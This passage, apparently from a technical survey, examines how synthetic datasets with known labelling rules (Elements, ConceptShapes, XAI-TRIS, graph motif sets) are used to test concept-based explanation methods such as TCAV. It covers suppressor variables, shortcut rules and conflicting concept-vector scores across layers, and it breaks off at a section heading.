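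The order of construction matters when testing explanations. The class of an Elements picture depends on its colours, shapes and textures, so if a method reports that stripes matter for "striped triangles", its report matches the labelling rule. In ConceptShapes, stripes appear more or less often with the class "triangle-circle" but don't determine it. A method that reports that stripes matter there may be describing the network correctly, but this can't be confirmed from the labelling rule. ConceptShapes is better suited to studying how models behave as concepts become more informative, which is what Opsahl and Antun made it for.

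### Rules with "or" and "not"

A class can also depend on something being absent. In *Discriminative Attribution Dataset B*, Adjavon, Eckstein and Funke (2025) define three classes by whether a circle, a square or a triangle is missing. Each picture must contain the other two shapes so that it has exactly one label. The dataset is hard for heat maps because a missing shape has no pixels to highlight.

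Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, use more elaborate rules. Their method, FLUENT, explains a picture by selecting the most fitting of several rules written by experts. To test it they needed pictures for which the correct rule was known, so they made a dataset with 16 concepts, each of them a distinct visual pattern with an invented name. The generator places the patterns at random positions and scales on a tiled background of 224 × 224 pixels. There are three classes with two rules each, and every rule mentions eight concepts. One of the rules for the class "Kallow" is

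(Alorn or Vornex) and (Frib or Voop) and not Krad and not Zandool and not Heffix and not Sorbax.

A picture that contains just Alorn and Frib satisfies it. If we add Krad, the picture no longer does, but it now satisfies the other Kallow rule:

(Alorn or Vornex) and (Krad or Zandool) and not Guffit and not Smeek and not Hebda and not Wexil.

The label stays the same while the reason for it changes, so the label alone can't show whether an explanation gives the right reason. Two differently trained versions of one network both predicted the right class for more than 94% of test pictures, but FLUENT selected the right rule for 93.7% with one version and 54.0% with the other. FLUENT relies partly on separate concept predictors, and its rule-selection figures mostly reflect how well those predictors could recognise the concepts from the network's activations. The figures therefore don't show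 which rule either version of the network followed.

Each picture must satisfy only one rule. The two Kallow rules can't both hold, since one requires Krad or Zandool and the other excludes both. Mirhaji and colleagues had a computer check every pair of rules against all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations of the 16 concepts, each present or absent.

The rules also leave most combinations without a class. In each rule, each of the two "or" pairs holds in three of four cases, the four excluded concepts must be absent, and the eight concepts the rule doesn't mention are free. That makes 3 × 3 × 2⁸ = 2,304 combinations per rule and 13,824 for all six, or 21% of the total. The generator has to avoid the other 79%, which can create unintended correlations. Suppose a program includes A and B independently, each half the time, but the only rules are "A and not B" and "B and not A". Once the images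 that fit neither rule are discarded, A and B never appear together. The joint probabilities are therefore worth measuring again in the finished dataset.

Four of the 16 concepts (Floom, Opple, Yintar and Zorf) are distractors, so an explanation that names Floom as a reason for the class contradicts the rule. The explanation may still describe the network correctly if Floom happens to be more common in one class than in the others. A distractor is therefore a fair test only if it is about equally common in all classes.

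The same goes for anything else in the picture, but Mirhaji and colleagues didn't control the choice of backgrounds, so a network might have learned to recognise a class partly by its background tiles. The test pictures also changed with the size of the training set. One rule for the class "Vumble" accounted for 33 of that class's 100 test pictures when there were 500 training images per class, and for 62 when there were 5,000. If accuracy differs between those two settings, we can't tell whether the cause is the additional training images or the different test pictures.

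### Speed and variety

Changing a rule or a probability requires new images, so the generator's speed matters. Nicolson and colleagues report that generating one image takes 0.004 seconds for Elements and 4 seconds for CLEVR, a dataset of rendered 3D scenes made to test visual reasoning. At those speeds, 100,000 images take less than seven minutes with Elements and more than four and a half days with CLEVR. A team could use Elements to generate a dozen datasets of that size, each with a different correlation, in an afternoon.

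Two other collections, dSprites and 3D Shapes, are fixed sets of images. According to Matthey (2024), in *dSprites dataset*, the dSprites images measure 64 × 64 pixels and vary in shape (3 values), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Each combination occurs exactly once, for a total of 737,280 images, according to documentation by Cerebras. The factors are therefore uncorrelated, and a researcher who wants a correlation has to leave images out. 3D Shapes has 480,000 images. According to Google DeepMind's *3dshapes*, it was used to assess disentanglement, which means how far a method that learns without labels gives each factor of variation its own variable. For both collections, a researcher who wants a class that depends on several concepts has to write the rule first.

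Nicolson and colleagues estimate that even the simple version of Elements allows about 10¹⁰ different pictures with just one object in them. A rough count supports this. There are 36 kinds of object, 103 whole-number brightness values and 33 sizes, and an object of average size fits into the canvas at about 37,000 positions. Multiplying these gives about 4.5 billion pictures, and a few different texture shifts per object are enough to reach 10 billion.

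Elements is less varied than its number of pictures suggests, because most of them differ only by a pixel in position or a shade in brightness. For testing concept methods, it matters more that there are 36 kinds of object and that each picture contains four objects. dSprites shows a single white shape in each image, so it can't be used to test whether a network confuses a striped triangle with a solid triangle next to a striped circle.

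## When the rule in the data is also the rule in the model

A network can label images correctly without following the labelling rule, so researchers need evidence that it follows the rule before they judge explanations by that rule. They can design the classes so that a network can reach high accuracy only by following the rule, or they can change the concepts in test images and measure how the output changes.

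### From accuracy to use

Nicolson and colleagues rely on the design of the classes. They grant that the labelling rule gives only the data ground truth. Their argument for getting from there to the model ground truth can be set out as follows:

1. The dataset has a class for every combination of two or three concepts.
2. The network classifies new pictures almost without error.
3. A network can do this only if the activations before its last layer represent the concepts in a linearly separable way, meaning that a linear classifier can tell pictures with a concept from pictures without it.
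4. Therefore each concept influences the predictions as the labelling rule specifies.

Premise 1 is true of the standard version by construction, though it fails once the makers forbid some of the combinations.

For premise 2, Nicolson and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.98% on validation pictures. This is less decisive than it sounds, because no picture belongs to more than 16 of the 153 classes, so a network that always answered no would be right at least 89% of the time. If all 90 kinds of object are equally likely, 1 − (89/90)⁴ = 4.4% of pictures belong to a rare class such as "spotted cyan triangles". A network that always answered no for this class would get 4.4% / 153 = 0.029% of all its answers wrong, which is more than the 0.02% that the reported accuracy allows. The network therefore can't have ignored even one class entirely, although it may have made many mistakes on one.

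Premise 3 is doubtful as it stands. Because the last layer is linear, high accuracy requires each class to be linearly separable, but "red" is not a class. Suppose the last layer receives two activations, the first positive when there is a red square and the second positive when there is a red triangle. Two pictures with something red in them might have activations (1, −9) and (−9, 1), and two pictures with nothing red might have (−1, −1) and (−7, −7). Both pairs average (−4, −4), so every linear function has the same average on each pair. No linear classifier can therefore separate them, even though the network recognises both classes perfectly. Trained networks may never behave like this. In the layers that Nicolson and colleagues analysed, linear classifiers detected the shapes with more than 93% accuracy, but that was measured separately and doesn't follow from the accuracy on the classes.

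The conclusion does not need premise 3. In a picture with one green triangle, recolouring the triangle red changes the correct answers for both "green triangles" and "red triangles". The network classifies pictures of both kinds almost without error, so its answers nearly always change too. Since only the colour is different, colour must influence the output. The same reasoning works for shapes and textures. It requires that the pictures on which the researchers measured accuracy include both versions, and that nothing else changes along with the concept.

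I think this shorter argument is sound for Elements in its standard form, but it concerns the network's answers, not the output values that determine them. Suppose the network answers yes to "striped triangles" whenever its output is above zero, and outputs 5 for a blue striped triangle and 6 for a red one. Colour never affects the answer, so accuracy is perfect, yet red raises the output. A high TCAV score for red could therefore be faithful to this network even though red plays no part in the labelling rule.

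### Three versions of one dataset

The argument from accuracy gets weaker as concepts become correlated. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the simple Elements dataset:

- In E1, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In E2, only triangles can be red, though triangles can also be green or blue. This leaves 27 of the 36 kinds of object and removes classes such as "red circles".
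- In E3, triangles must also be red, so the two concepts always occur together. This leaves 21 kinds of object and removes classes such as "blue triangles" as well.

In E2, red received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". To decide whether the network used red or the score was misleading, Nicolson and colleagues looked at the test set. Of its 5,000 images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of these correctly. They concluded that the network was unlikely to be using red, and attributed the high score to the association between the two concept vectors.

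The table compares the labelling rule with two other rules a network might have learned. Each entry is the answer a striped object would receive.

| Striped object | Versions with this object | Triangular | Triangular and red | Triangular or red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | E1, E2, E3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Blue triangle | E1, E2 | yes | no | yes |
| Blue square | E1, E2, E3 | no | no | no |
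| Red square | E1 | no | no | yes |

The 2,374 correct answers are evidence against the rule "triangular and red", because a network using it would have missed the green and blue triangles. They are not evidence against "triangular or red". A network using that rule would make mistakes only by answering yes to striped red objects of other shapes, and E2 has none, so it would score exactly as well as a network using the labelling rule. To tell these two rules apart, researchers would have to test the network on pictures of striped red objects that aren't triangles, such as squares.

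This is reasoning about what the test can detect, not a finding that the network used red. The network may not have needed red, because it has to recognise triangles anyway to tell blue triangles from blue squares. But networks usually pick up colour more easily than shape, and the usual training methods reward greater confidence even when the answer is already right, so red could be useful as additional evidence. Even correct answers for striped red squares would not rule out a weak influence from red. That would require comparing the network's outputs for the same square in red and in blue.

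A network's accuracy on E3 does not indicate which rule it learned, because networks that look for striped triangles, striped red things, or either one would all give the same answer to every picture in the dataset.

### Measuring what the network uses

Kim and colleagues measured more directly how much networks relied on the image or the caption. They trained four networks on captioned photographs, each with a different share of wrong captions, and treated accuracy on photographs without captions as an approximate ground truth for reliance on the image. They then tested TCAV and saliency maps against this measure.

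The TCAV experiment used separate concept vectors for the picture and the caption, and isolated the caption by shuffling all the other pixels. For cabs, the TCAV score for the picture was high, in line with the model's accuracy on images without captions. For cucumbers, that accuracy rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the score for the picture.

The agreement is good evidence for TCAV, though it comes from only four networks. But removing the captions tests only whether the picture is enough by itself. Suppose a matching picture adds 2 to the output for a class and a matching caption adds 3. Without captions, a picture of a cab still gets 2 for "cab" and 0 for everything else, so accuracy stays at 100%. But if we write "cucumber" on the picture, "cucumber" gets 3 and "cab" gets 2, so the network answers "cucumber". The caption influences this network more than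 the picture does, and only a test with contradictory captions would show that.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used test images with every combination of the concepts. Its method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), is for models that take images and text and respond with text. VCR resembles TCAV, but a second model labels the probe images by rating how well each of thousands of words fits them, and the result is the average derivative instead of the share of derivatives that are positive.

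To validate it, they drew simple pictures with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. For each pair, they made training sets of 400 pictures with five different correlations between the features and the label, and fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B on each set. They then measured how each feature affected the model's answers on 200 new pictures: 50 with both features, 50 with neither, and 50 with each one alone. The effect of red, for example, is the average probability of a "positive" answer when red is present minus the average when it is absent.

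Suppose the average probability is 0.9 with red alone, 0.1 with green alone, 0.6 with both and 0.4 with neither. The effect of red is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 − (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5, and the effect of green is (0.1 + 0.6)/2 − (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = −0.3. Green appears equally often in pictures with and without red, so its effect doesn't distort the estimate for red. E2 doesn't contain the pictures needed for this comparison.

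Over 800 comparisons, the VCR scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the method failed for the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, top or bottom). For two of the six successful pairs, the words the researchers had expected to matter were not significant, so they chose "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube" from the highest-ranked words instead. This is understandable, but choosing the words after seeing the results makes agreement more likely.

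A simpler method, which correlates the word ratings with the model's answers without using the model's internals, tended to match the measured effects slightly better. Such agreement therefore doesn't prove that a method detects what happens inside a model. Janizek and colleagues separated the two methods with a second experiment. One feature predicted the label perfectly in both the training and probe pictures. The other appeared in 10% of positive and 90% of negative training pictures, but in 80% of positive and 20% of negative probe pictures. VCR gave this second feature a negative effect, which they counted as correct, in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for the simpler method.

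The difference is large, and it shows that correlations in the probe images mislead the simpler method. The 92% figure is less reliable, because it counts a negative score as correct based on the training data. The first feature was enough to predict every training label, so a model could have ignored the second. The second feature's true effect would then be zero, and a negative score would be wrong. Janizek and colleagues also compared the scores with measured effects, which is a better test.

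### Suppressor variables

So far the worry has been that a network might use something that predicts the class. It can also have good reason to use something that doesn't. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example with two features. Let the class be z = 1 or z = −1, and let η be noise that has nothing to do with the class. The features are

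x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

x₁ could be the measured brightness of an object, and η a lamp's contribution to it. If x₁ = 2, the class could be −1 under a strong lamp (η = 3) or 1 under a weak one (η = 1). Subtracting x₂, which equals η, gives the correct class in both cases, since 2 − 3 = −1 and 2 − 1 = 1. The model x₁ − x₂ is always right, although x₂ alone is useless for predicting the class. A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable.

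Suppressors matter only when the noise in the two features is correlated. In a more general version of the example, the noise has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and the best linear classifier weights x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. The weight on x₂ is zero when c = 0, and it is −0.8 times the weight on x₁ when c = 0.8 and the standard deviations are equal.

Wilming and colleagues adopt a definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the class. Since x₂ has no such association, an explanation that gives it any importance is mistaken under this definition. They prove that many popular methods make this mistake. Tests that remove or shuffle a feature and measure the loss in performance also assign importance to x₂, which Wilming and colleagues consider a flaw in the tests.

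That verdict seems wrong for a test of faithfulness. The model does use x₂, since changing x₂ from 3 to 1 while x₁ stays at 2 changes its answer. The definition makes more sense for someone who wants to learn about the world, such as a doctor who reads a heat map to find diseased tissue. The data ground truth and the model ground truth differ here even though the model is perfect.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image datasets with suppressors. Each 64 × 64 pixel image contains a T or an L made of four blocks or, in one version, both shapes. The answer key is the set of pixels that belong to the shapes. Some backgrounds have independent noise in every pixel. In others, the researchers smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The pixels around a shape then act as suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate and remove the noise beneath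 the shape.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods that assign importance to pixels, on three kinds of model. One of their measures is the share of total importance that falls on the key, so a map with 6 units on the shape and 4 on the background scores 0.6. It doesn't penalise a map for leaving out part of the shape, since they accept that a model may use only some of those pixels. Scores were usually lower with the smoothed backgrounds, and the researchers attribute this to suppressors. If they are right, some maps may have scored lower because they described the model correctly.

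With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge-detection filter beat nearly all the methods in two of the four tasks. The filter doesn't use the network, so its score can't be evidence of faithfulness. It does well because the ground truth is a shape, and the filter marks the shape's edges.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that it is hard to estimate how common suppressors are in practice. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that many test datasets exclude them by avoiding realistic correlations between object and background. In Elements, each object has its own brightness, so the rest of the picture does little to help a network judge it. If a single simulated lamp lit the whole picture, the background could become a suppressor for colour.

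### Redundant evidence

A network may also use only part of what the answer key contains, or a different property that happens to produce the same labels. Researchers have studied this most closely with graph networks, whose input is a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges). To build the usual synthetic datasets, researchers attach a small pattern, called a motif, to a random graph, and the motif determines the class. A common motif is the "house", a square with a triangle on top.

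*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber and colleagues, 2021) warns against scoring explanations by how well they match the motif. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the argument, part of the motif may be enough for the correct output, so an explanation shouldn't have to include the rest. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber et al. (2021) found that the square or the triangle of the house motif alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, as did the complete motif.

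Faber and colleagues also describe a network that uses only one of two motifs. It predicts "class A" by default and switches to "class B" when it detects B's motif. A method that doesn't highlight A's motif is then correct, because that motif has no influence on the output. The same could happen with a dataset of drawings that each contain either a triangle or a square.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, give the clearest case of a second rule. They trained three types of graph network on four synthetic datasets, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. In one dataset, the class depends on whether the graph contains a house or a ring of five nodes. A house has six edges and the ring has five, so the average number of edges at a node was 2.08 in every graph with a house and 2 in every graph with a ring. A network can therefore get every label right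 by estimating this average, without recognising a house. The same shortcut worked in two of the other three datasets.

Fontanesi and colleagues then compared explanations with two answer keys: the original motif, and the nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average. A score of 1 means the explanation ranked every node in the key above all others, and random rankings score about 0.5. For one type of network, the Graph Echo State Network, the CAM method scored 0.77 against the motif and 1.0 against the second key. An evaluator with only the motif would have faulted CAM for an apparently correct explanation.

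The evidence that this network used the average is indirect because it comes from explanation methods, whose reliability is in question. Integrated Gradients, one of the two methods Fontanesi and colleagues relied on, also scored perfectly against the new key for other networks that probably followed the motif. They suspect this is a side effect of using gradients. CAM, the other method, is more convincing because it distinguished between the networks. A direct test would use graphs that contain a house but have the same average as graphs with a ring.

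Pictures can also contain redundant evidence, even when the rule is unambiguous. In the standard version of Elements, if all kinds of object are equally likely, about 10% of the pictures with a striped triangle contain at least two. Removing just one leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a method that removes objects one at a time would rate each of these triangles as unimportant.

### Checks for a test dataset

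DFKI's catalogue of evaluation methods advises that a synthetic dataset should ideally allow only one valid reason for each label, and notes that many don't. The failures described above suggest some checks that makers and users of such datasets can carry out:

- Report accuracy for each class separately. A high average can hide a rare class that the network never learned, and an explanation of a class it can't recognise has no reason to match the rule.
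- Look for other rules that fit all the training labels, including crude ones such as the number of striped pixels. If a threshold on one simple quantity separates the classes, as it did with the graphs, the network may have learned that instead.
- Test the network on combinations that the training set lacks, such as striped red squares. Otherwise "triangular or red" can pass for "triangular".
- Change one concept at a time and record the output as well as the answer. This reveals influences too weak to cause errors, and classes that the network assigns by default.
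- Remove what the answer key names, and compare the loss in performance with that from removing random parts. In *GInX-Eval* (2023), removing the key's edges made graph networks much worse, but on all datasets except one, removing random edges did similar damage, so the drop alone was weak evidence that the key was right.
- Measure how the distractors correlate with the concepts, and decide beforehand whether a suppressor counts as a correct answer. Otherwise a faithful explanation may lose marks for naming something the network really uses.
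- Score an edge filter or a random explanation against the same key. If it does as well as the methods under test, the key rewards something other than faithfulness.
- Repeat the test with several types of network. Two networks with perfect accuracy may follow different rules, and a key that is right for one can be wrong for the other.

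## Testing concept vectors on the Elements dataset

The standard Elements network classifies almost every picture correctly, so the labelling rule is a reasonable, though imperfect, guide to which concepts the network uses. Nicolson and colleagues used this to test some assumptions behind concept activation vectors (CAVs). CAV users tend to assume that a vector labelled "red" represents only red, that vectors from different layers will give the same answer, and that the position of the red objects doesn't matter. None of these assumptions was true in general. The same tests on ImageNet produced similar conflicts between scores, but there it was much harder to tell which score to believe.

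### The network and the expected scores

The network has six layers. Each applies a convolution (a set of small filters that slide over the picture), rescales the results and replaces negative values with zero. After the sixth layer, the network averages the results over all positions and computes the class outputs in one linear step. Nicolson and colleagues trained it until more than 99.99% of its answers on the training pictures were correct.

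The experiments used only layers in which the linear classifiers recognised concepts with at least 90% accuracy on new probe pictures. This ruled out the second layer, where colours were easy to recognise but shapes and textures were harder. The experiments also left out the sixth layer because only linear steps follow it.

The researchers used 30 CAVs per concept and layer and their usual significance threshold of p < 0.01, which is sensible given the number of tests. The simple version of Elements has 10 concepts and 69 classes, or 690 concept-class pairs per layer. If no concept had any effect, about 35 pairs would still appear significant at a threshold of 0.05, and about 7 at 0.01.

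The labelling rule determines the expected result for every pair of concept and class. For "striped triangles", stripes and triangle should score high. Any other concept should score low if its presence makes the class less likely, and should not be significant if it is uninformative. To tell which applies, we can calculate the probability that a picture contains a striped triangle, given one property of one of its four objects. The table gives this probability for E1, in which all 36 kinds of object are equally likely, and for E2, in which only triangles can be red, assuming its 27 remaining kinds are also equally likely.

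| Known about one object | Expected score | Chance of a striped triangle, E1 | Chance of a striped triangle, E2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 29.4% | 37.6% |
| It is striped | high | 42.2% | 53.2% |
| It is a triangle | high | 48.6% | 53.2% |
| It is red | not significant | 29.4% | 53.2% |
| It is green or blue | not significant | 29.4% | 35.6% |
| It is solid or spotted | low | 23.0% | 29.8% |
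| It has another shape | low | 23.0% | 29.8% |

In E1, colour does not help predict whether an image contains a striped triangle, as the class rule would suggest. E2 has the same rule, but there a red object is as good a sign of a striped triangle as a striped object is. In the actual E2 test set, 47.5% of images contained striped triangles, so the kinds of object were not equally common, but red is still a useful sign because every red object is a triangle.

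### The vectors for red and triangle

Nicolson and colleagues measured how concepts are associated by computing the average cosine similarity between the CAVs for each pair of concepts. In E1, red and triangle had no positive association. In E2, the association was positive but small. In E3, where red and triangle occur only together, their CAVs were almost as similar as CAVs for a single concept whose training sets differ only in the random images.

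The probe pictures changed along with the training pictures, so the results don't establish that the network increasingly merged the two concepts. A probe picture for red contains four red objects, and in E2 the only red objects are triangles. The positive examples for the "red" classifier therefore contained only triangles.

The effect of this could be large. Imagine a network that keeps the concepts perfectly separate, with one activation equal to the share of objects that are red and another equal to the share that are triangles. We can fit CAVs by subtracting the average for random pictures from the average for pictures of the concept:

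- In E1, this gives (1, 1/4) − (1/3, 1/4) = (2/3, 0) for red and (1/3, 1) − (1/3, 1/4) = (0, 3/4) for triangle. Their cosine similarity is 0.
- In E2, it gives (1, 1) − (1/9, 1/3) = (8/9, 2/3) for red and (1/3, 1) − (1/9, 1/3) = (2/9, 2/3) for triangle. Their cosine similarity is 0.82.
- In E3, the positive examples for red and for triangle are the same kind of picture, so the two vectors are identical.

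A network that never confuses red with triangles would produce the same trend. The E3 result is almost inevitable and mainly confirms that the measurement works. The small similarity in E2 suggests that the classifiers Nicolson and colleagues used separated the concepts better than simple subtraction did.

They also checked entanglement more directly, by taking the dot product of each vector with the activations for new pictures. In E2 and E3, pictures of red objects scored higher than random pictures on the triangle vector, and pictures of triangles scored higher on the red vector. This test has the same weakness, because the new pictures followed the training distribution. The red objects in them were triangles, so they should score high even on a flawless triangle vector. Pictures of red squares and circles would settle whether the triangle vector also encodes red. The Elements program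 can draw these, although E2's training set contained none.

In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) ran a test much like E3 on handwritten digits, with each of the ten digits always in its own colour. Each digit's CAV was most similar to the CAV of its colour, and vice versa. They count this as a success because they want concept vectors to reflect known relationships in the data. The same result is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a network uses the digit or the colour, since neither vector can show which one it uses.

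On ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for bicycle, road and hedge. Hedge is probably there because many of the probe pictures of hedges also show a path or road. This is a guess based on looking at the pictures, and there is no version of ImageNet without that association to test it against. With Elements, the researchers changed only the association between red and triangles, so the trend must come from it, whether through the network or through the probe pictures.

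### Why "red" also means "not green"

Vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and green, often had negative similarities. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the red vector also encodes "not green" and "not blue". They think this happens because training favours opposed directions for concepts that can't occur in the same object.

The inference about the vector seems right, but the explanation may be unnecessary. Suppose again that the network has a separate activation for each colour, equal to the share of objects with that colour. With three colours, red pictures average (1, 0, 0) and random pictures average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the red vector is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The green vector is (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), and their cosine similarity is −1/2. With k equally common colours, the similarity is −1/(k − 1). It is negative because pictures full of red objects contain less green than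 random pictures, and the classifier can use that difference.

The formula also predicts that the effect shrinks as the number of colours grows, from −1/2 with the three colours of the simple version to −1/5 with the six of the standard version. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in the standard version, and noticed that the average within each group varied roughly with the number of concepts in it. They doubt that natural images would show such neat groups, because real concepts seldom divide so cleanly.

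### Two readings of the score for red

For "striped triangles" in E1, only stripes and triangle had high TCAV scores across several layers, as expected. In E2, red also had high scores. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the red vector partly encoding triangles, but the network may also use red as additional evidence, as explained in the previous section.

A better argument for their reading is that a slight tilt towards triangles in the red vector is enough to produce a high score. If the first activation stands for triangles and the second for red, a red vector of about (0.2, 0.98) points almost entirely towards red. If the network ignores red, the gradient for "striped triangles" might be (3, 0), and the sensitivity is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the network also uses red, the gradient might be (3, 1), and the sensitivity is 0.6 + 0.98 = 1.58. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each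 sensitivity, so if every picture has the same gradient, the score is 1 in both cases.

With a clean red vector, (0, 1), the sensitivity would be 0 for the first network and 1 for the second. One could fit such a vector on red objects of every shape, or adjust the existing vectors until they are closer to perpendicular, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* proposes. If the score for red then falls to the level of random vectors, the high score in E2 was probably an artefact. But the red squares would be new to the E2 network and might produce unusual activations.

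Nicolson (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* that a gradient measures how the output would respond to an infinitesimal change in a feature. Even with a clean vector, it would not measure how much the model used that feature, which is what people usually want to know.

The known rule in Elements made the problem visible, though it didn't show which interpretation is correct. Red isn't part of the rule for striped triangles, so its high score stood out. On ImageNet, a high score for a concept that often accompanies the class would look reasonable, and few people would have looked for an error.

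### Why layers can't agree exactly

A TCAV score belongs to one layer, and an analyst who wants to explain the whole model has to hope that the choice of layer doesn't matter much. Nicolson and colleagues therefore asked when vectors in two layers have the same effect. Let f be the part of the network between them, so that it turns the earlier activations **a**₁ into the later activations **a**₂. The vectors **v**₁ and **v**₂ are consistent if, for every input,

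f(**a**₁ + **v**₁) = **a**₂ + **v**₂.

Adding **v**₁ before f must always have the same effect as adding **v**₂ after it. If f is linear, **v**₁ always changes the output by the same amount, and **v**₂ can be that change. But suppose f replaces negative values with zero, and **v**₁ adds 2 to a single activation. The output then rises by 2 if the activation is 1, by 1 if it is −1, and not at all if it is −5, so no single **v**₂ works for all three.

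The proof for smooth functions starts by rearranging the definition to **v**₂ = f(**a** + **v**₁) − f(**a**). The left side is the same for every **a**, so its derivative with respect to **a** is zero, which gives f′(**a** + **v**₁) = f′(**a**). In other words, the derivative of f repeats after every step of **v**₁. It must then consist of a constant average M and a part that oscillates around it, and integrating gives

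f(**a**) = g(**a**) + M**a** + **b**,

where g is periodic with period **v**₁. Over a full step g cancels out, which leaves **v**₂ = M**v**₁, so M can't be zero or **v**₂ would vanish. An example is f(a) = 2a + sin(2πa). A step of 1 always raises it by 2, but a step of 0.5 raises it by 1 from a = 0 and lowers it by 1 from a = 0.25. A network could in principle approximate such a function, but its period would have to match the CAV exactly, and Nicolson and colleagues consider that unlikely.

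The proof concerns steps of a fixed size, while TCAV uses infinitesimal ones. For an infinitesimal step and a single image, there is always a matching vector in the later layer, but that vector usually differs from image to image. TCAV scores from different layers therefore need not agree, though the proof does not establish how often they conflict.

The researchers measured how far real CAVs are from consistent by computing the consistency error, the length of the difference between the two sides of the definition. They scaled each step to about 1% of the average length of the layer's activations to keep the altered activations realistic. They measured the error for stripes vectors in a ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet. Ordinary CAVs had a smaller error than vectors from random images. The best vector an optimiser could find had a smaller error still, but it was above zero.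 Nicolson and colleagues suspect that vectors in different layers capture different components of a concept. When they generated images that strongly activate the "car" vector, those from early layers showed box-like shapes and those from later layers showed recognisable parts of cars.

### Contradictory scores for crosses and stripes

A concept's measured influence on a class can even change sign between layers. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence when measured in the fourth layer and a negative one in the fifth. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in both layers, so poor concept vectors don't obviously explain the reversal.

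Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say how sensitive the model is to crosses, but the labelling rule allows a firmer judgement. A cross is not a square, so it should count against the class or make no difference. An analyst who concluded from the fourth layer's score that crosses make the model more likely to predict solid red squares would almost certainly be wrong. The score may still describe the layer accurately, since a small step along that layer's cross vector does tend to raise the output. Perhaps the vector responds to something crosses and squares share, such as straight edges.

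For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, tests on the last layer examined indicated that stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard", while tests on earlier layers suggested that neither class was sensitive to them. The classifiers were more than 96% accurate in all these layers. Stripes seem right for tigers and odd for leopards, but the network might use them to tell big cats from other animals. ImageNet has no concept-to-class rule that could confirm or exclude this.

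The researchers measured how common such conflicts are by giving each concept-class pair a layer consistency score. This score is lower the more often significant TCAV scores indicate opposite directions of influence.

| | Simple Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 (all of them) | 96 (a selection) |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs below 0.5 | 158 (23%) | 13 (14%) |
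| Pairs below 0.2 | 38 (6%) | 7 (7%) |

Most layers agree most of the time, but almost a quarter of the pairs in Elements score below 0.5. The two columns are not a fair comparison of drawings with photographs, because for ImageNet the researchers chose 16 concepts and 6 classes and looked only at 8 late layers.

Agreement between layers is also weaker evidence than it appears. If every probe picture for red shows triangles, the vectors in all layers can pick up triangles, and their scores may agree for that reason.

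### Later attempts to make the scores agree

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) respond to these results in *E-TCAV*. They attribute the variability to the linear classifier, usually a support vector machine, and replace it with SignalCAV, a formula that divides the covariance between the activations and the concept label by the variance of the label. With yes-or-no labels, this gives the average activations with the concept minus the average without it, as in the first example of a CAV for stripes. Across five datasets and four types of network, SignalCAV made the scores less variable and more often significant.

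They also measured how well each layer agrees with the penultimate one, where calculating TCAV scores takes the least compute. Agreement for one concept is 1 minus the difference between its TCAV scores at the two layers. The average over concepts was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one. Layers with high agreement can still contradict each other. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have an agreement of 0.8, although the first suggests a positive influence and the second a negative one.

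A better classifier can't remove the instability that Wenkmann and Garreau found where derivatives are close to zero, which affects exactly the concepts that a class ignores, such as colour for striped triangles. Subtracting averages also captures whatever accompanies the concept in the probe pictures. In the imaginary E2 network, which kept red and triangle apart, this method produced vectors for the two concepts with a similarity of 0.82. SignalCAV may therefore make scores steadier without making them more faithful.

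*GCAV* (2025) instead replaces the separate vectors for each layer with a single global one. On a network trained on photographs, the original scores for zebras, spider webs and honeycombs fluctuated from layer to layer, and in one layer every concept tested scored high for "zebra". The global vector gave much steadier scores. But nobody knows what the scores should be for that network, so the experiment can't show whether the steadier scores are correct.

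Elements could help here because its class rules are known, so researchers could check whether a method had made the layers agree on something false, such as crosses being evidence for solid red squares. Nobody seems to have tried this. Aslam and colleagues used a different synthetic dataset, SCDB, which was inspired by skin lesions and contains large shapes with smaller shapes inside them. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the original Elements experiments either.

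### Stripes on the left and stripes on the right

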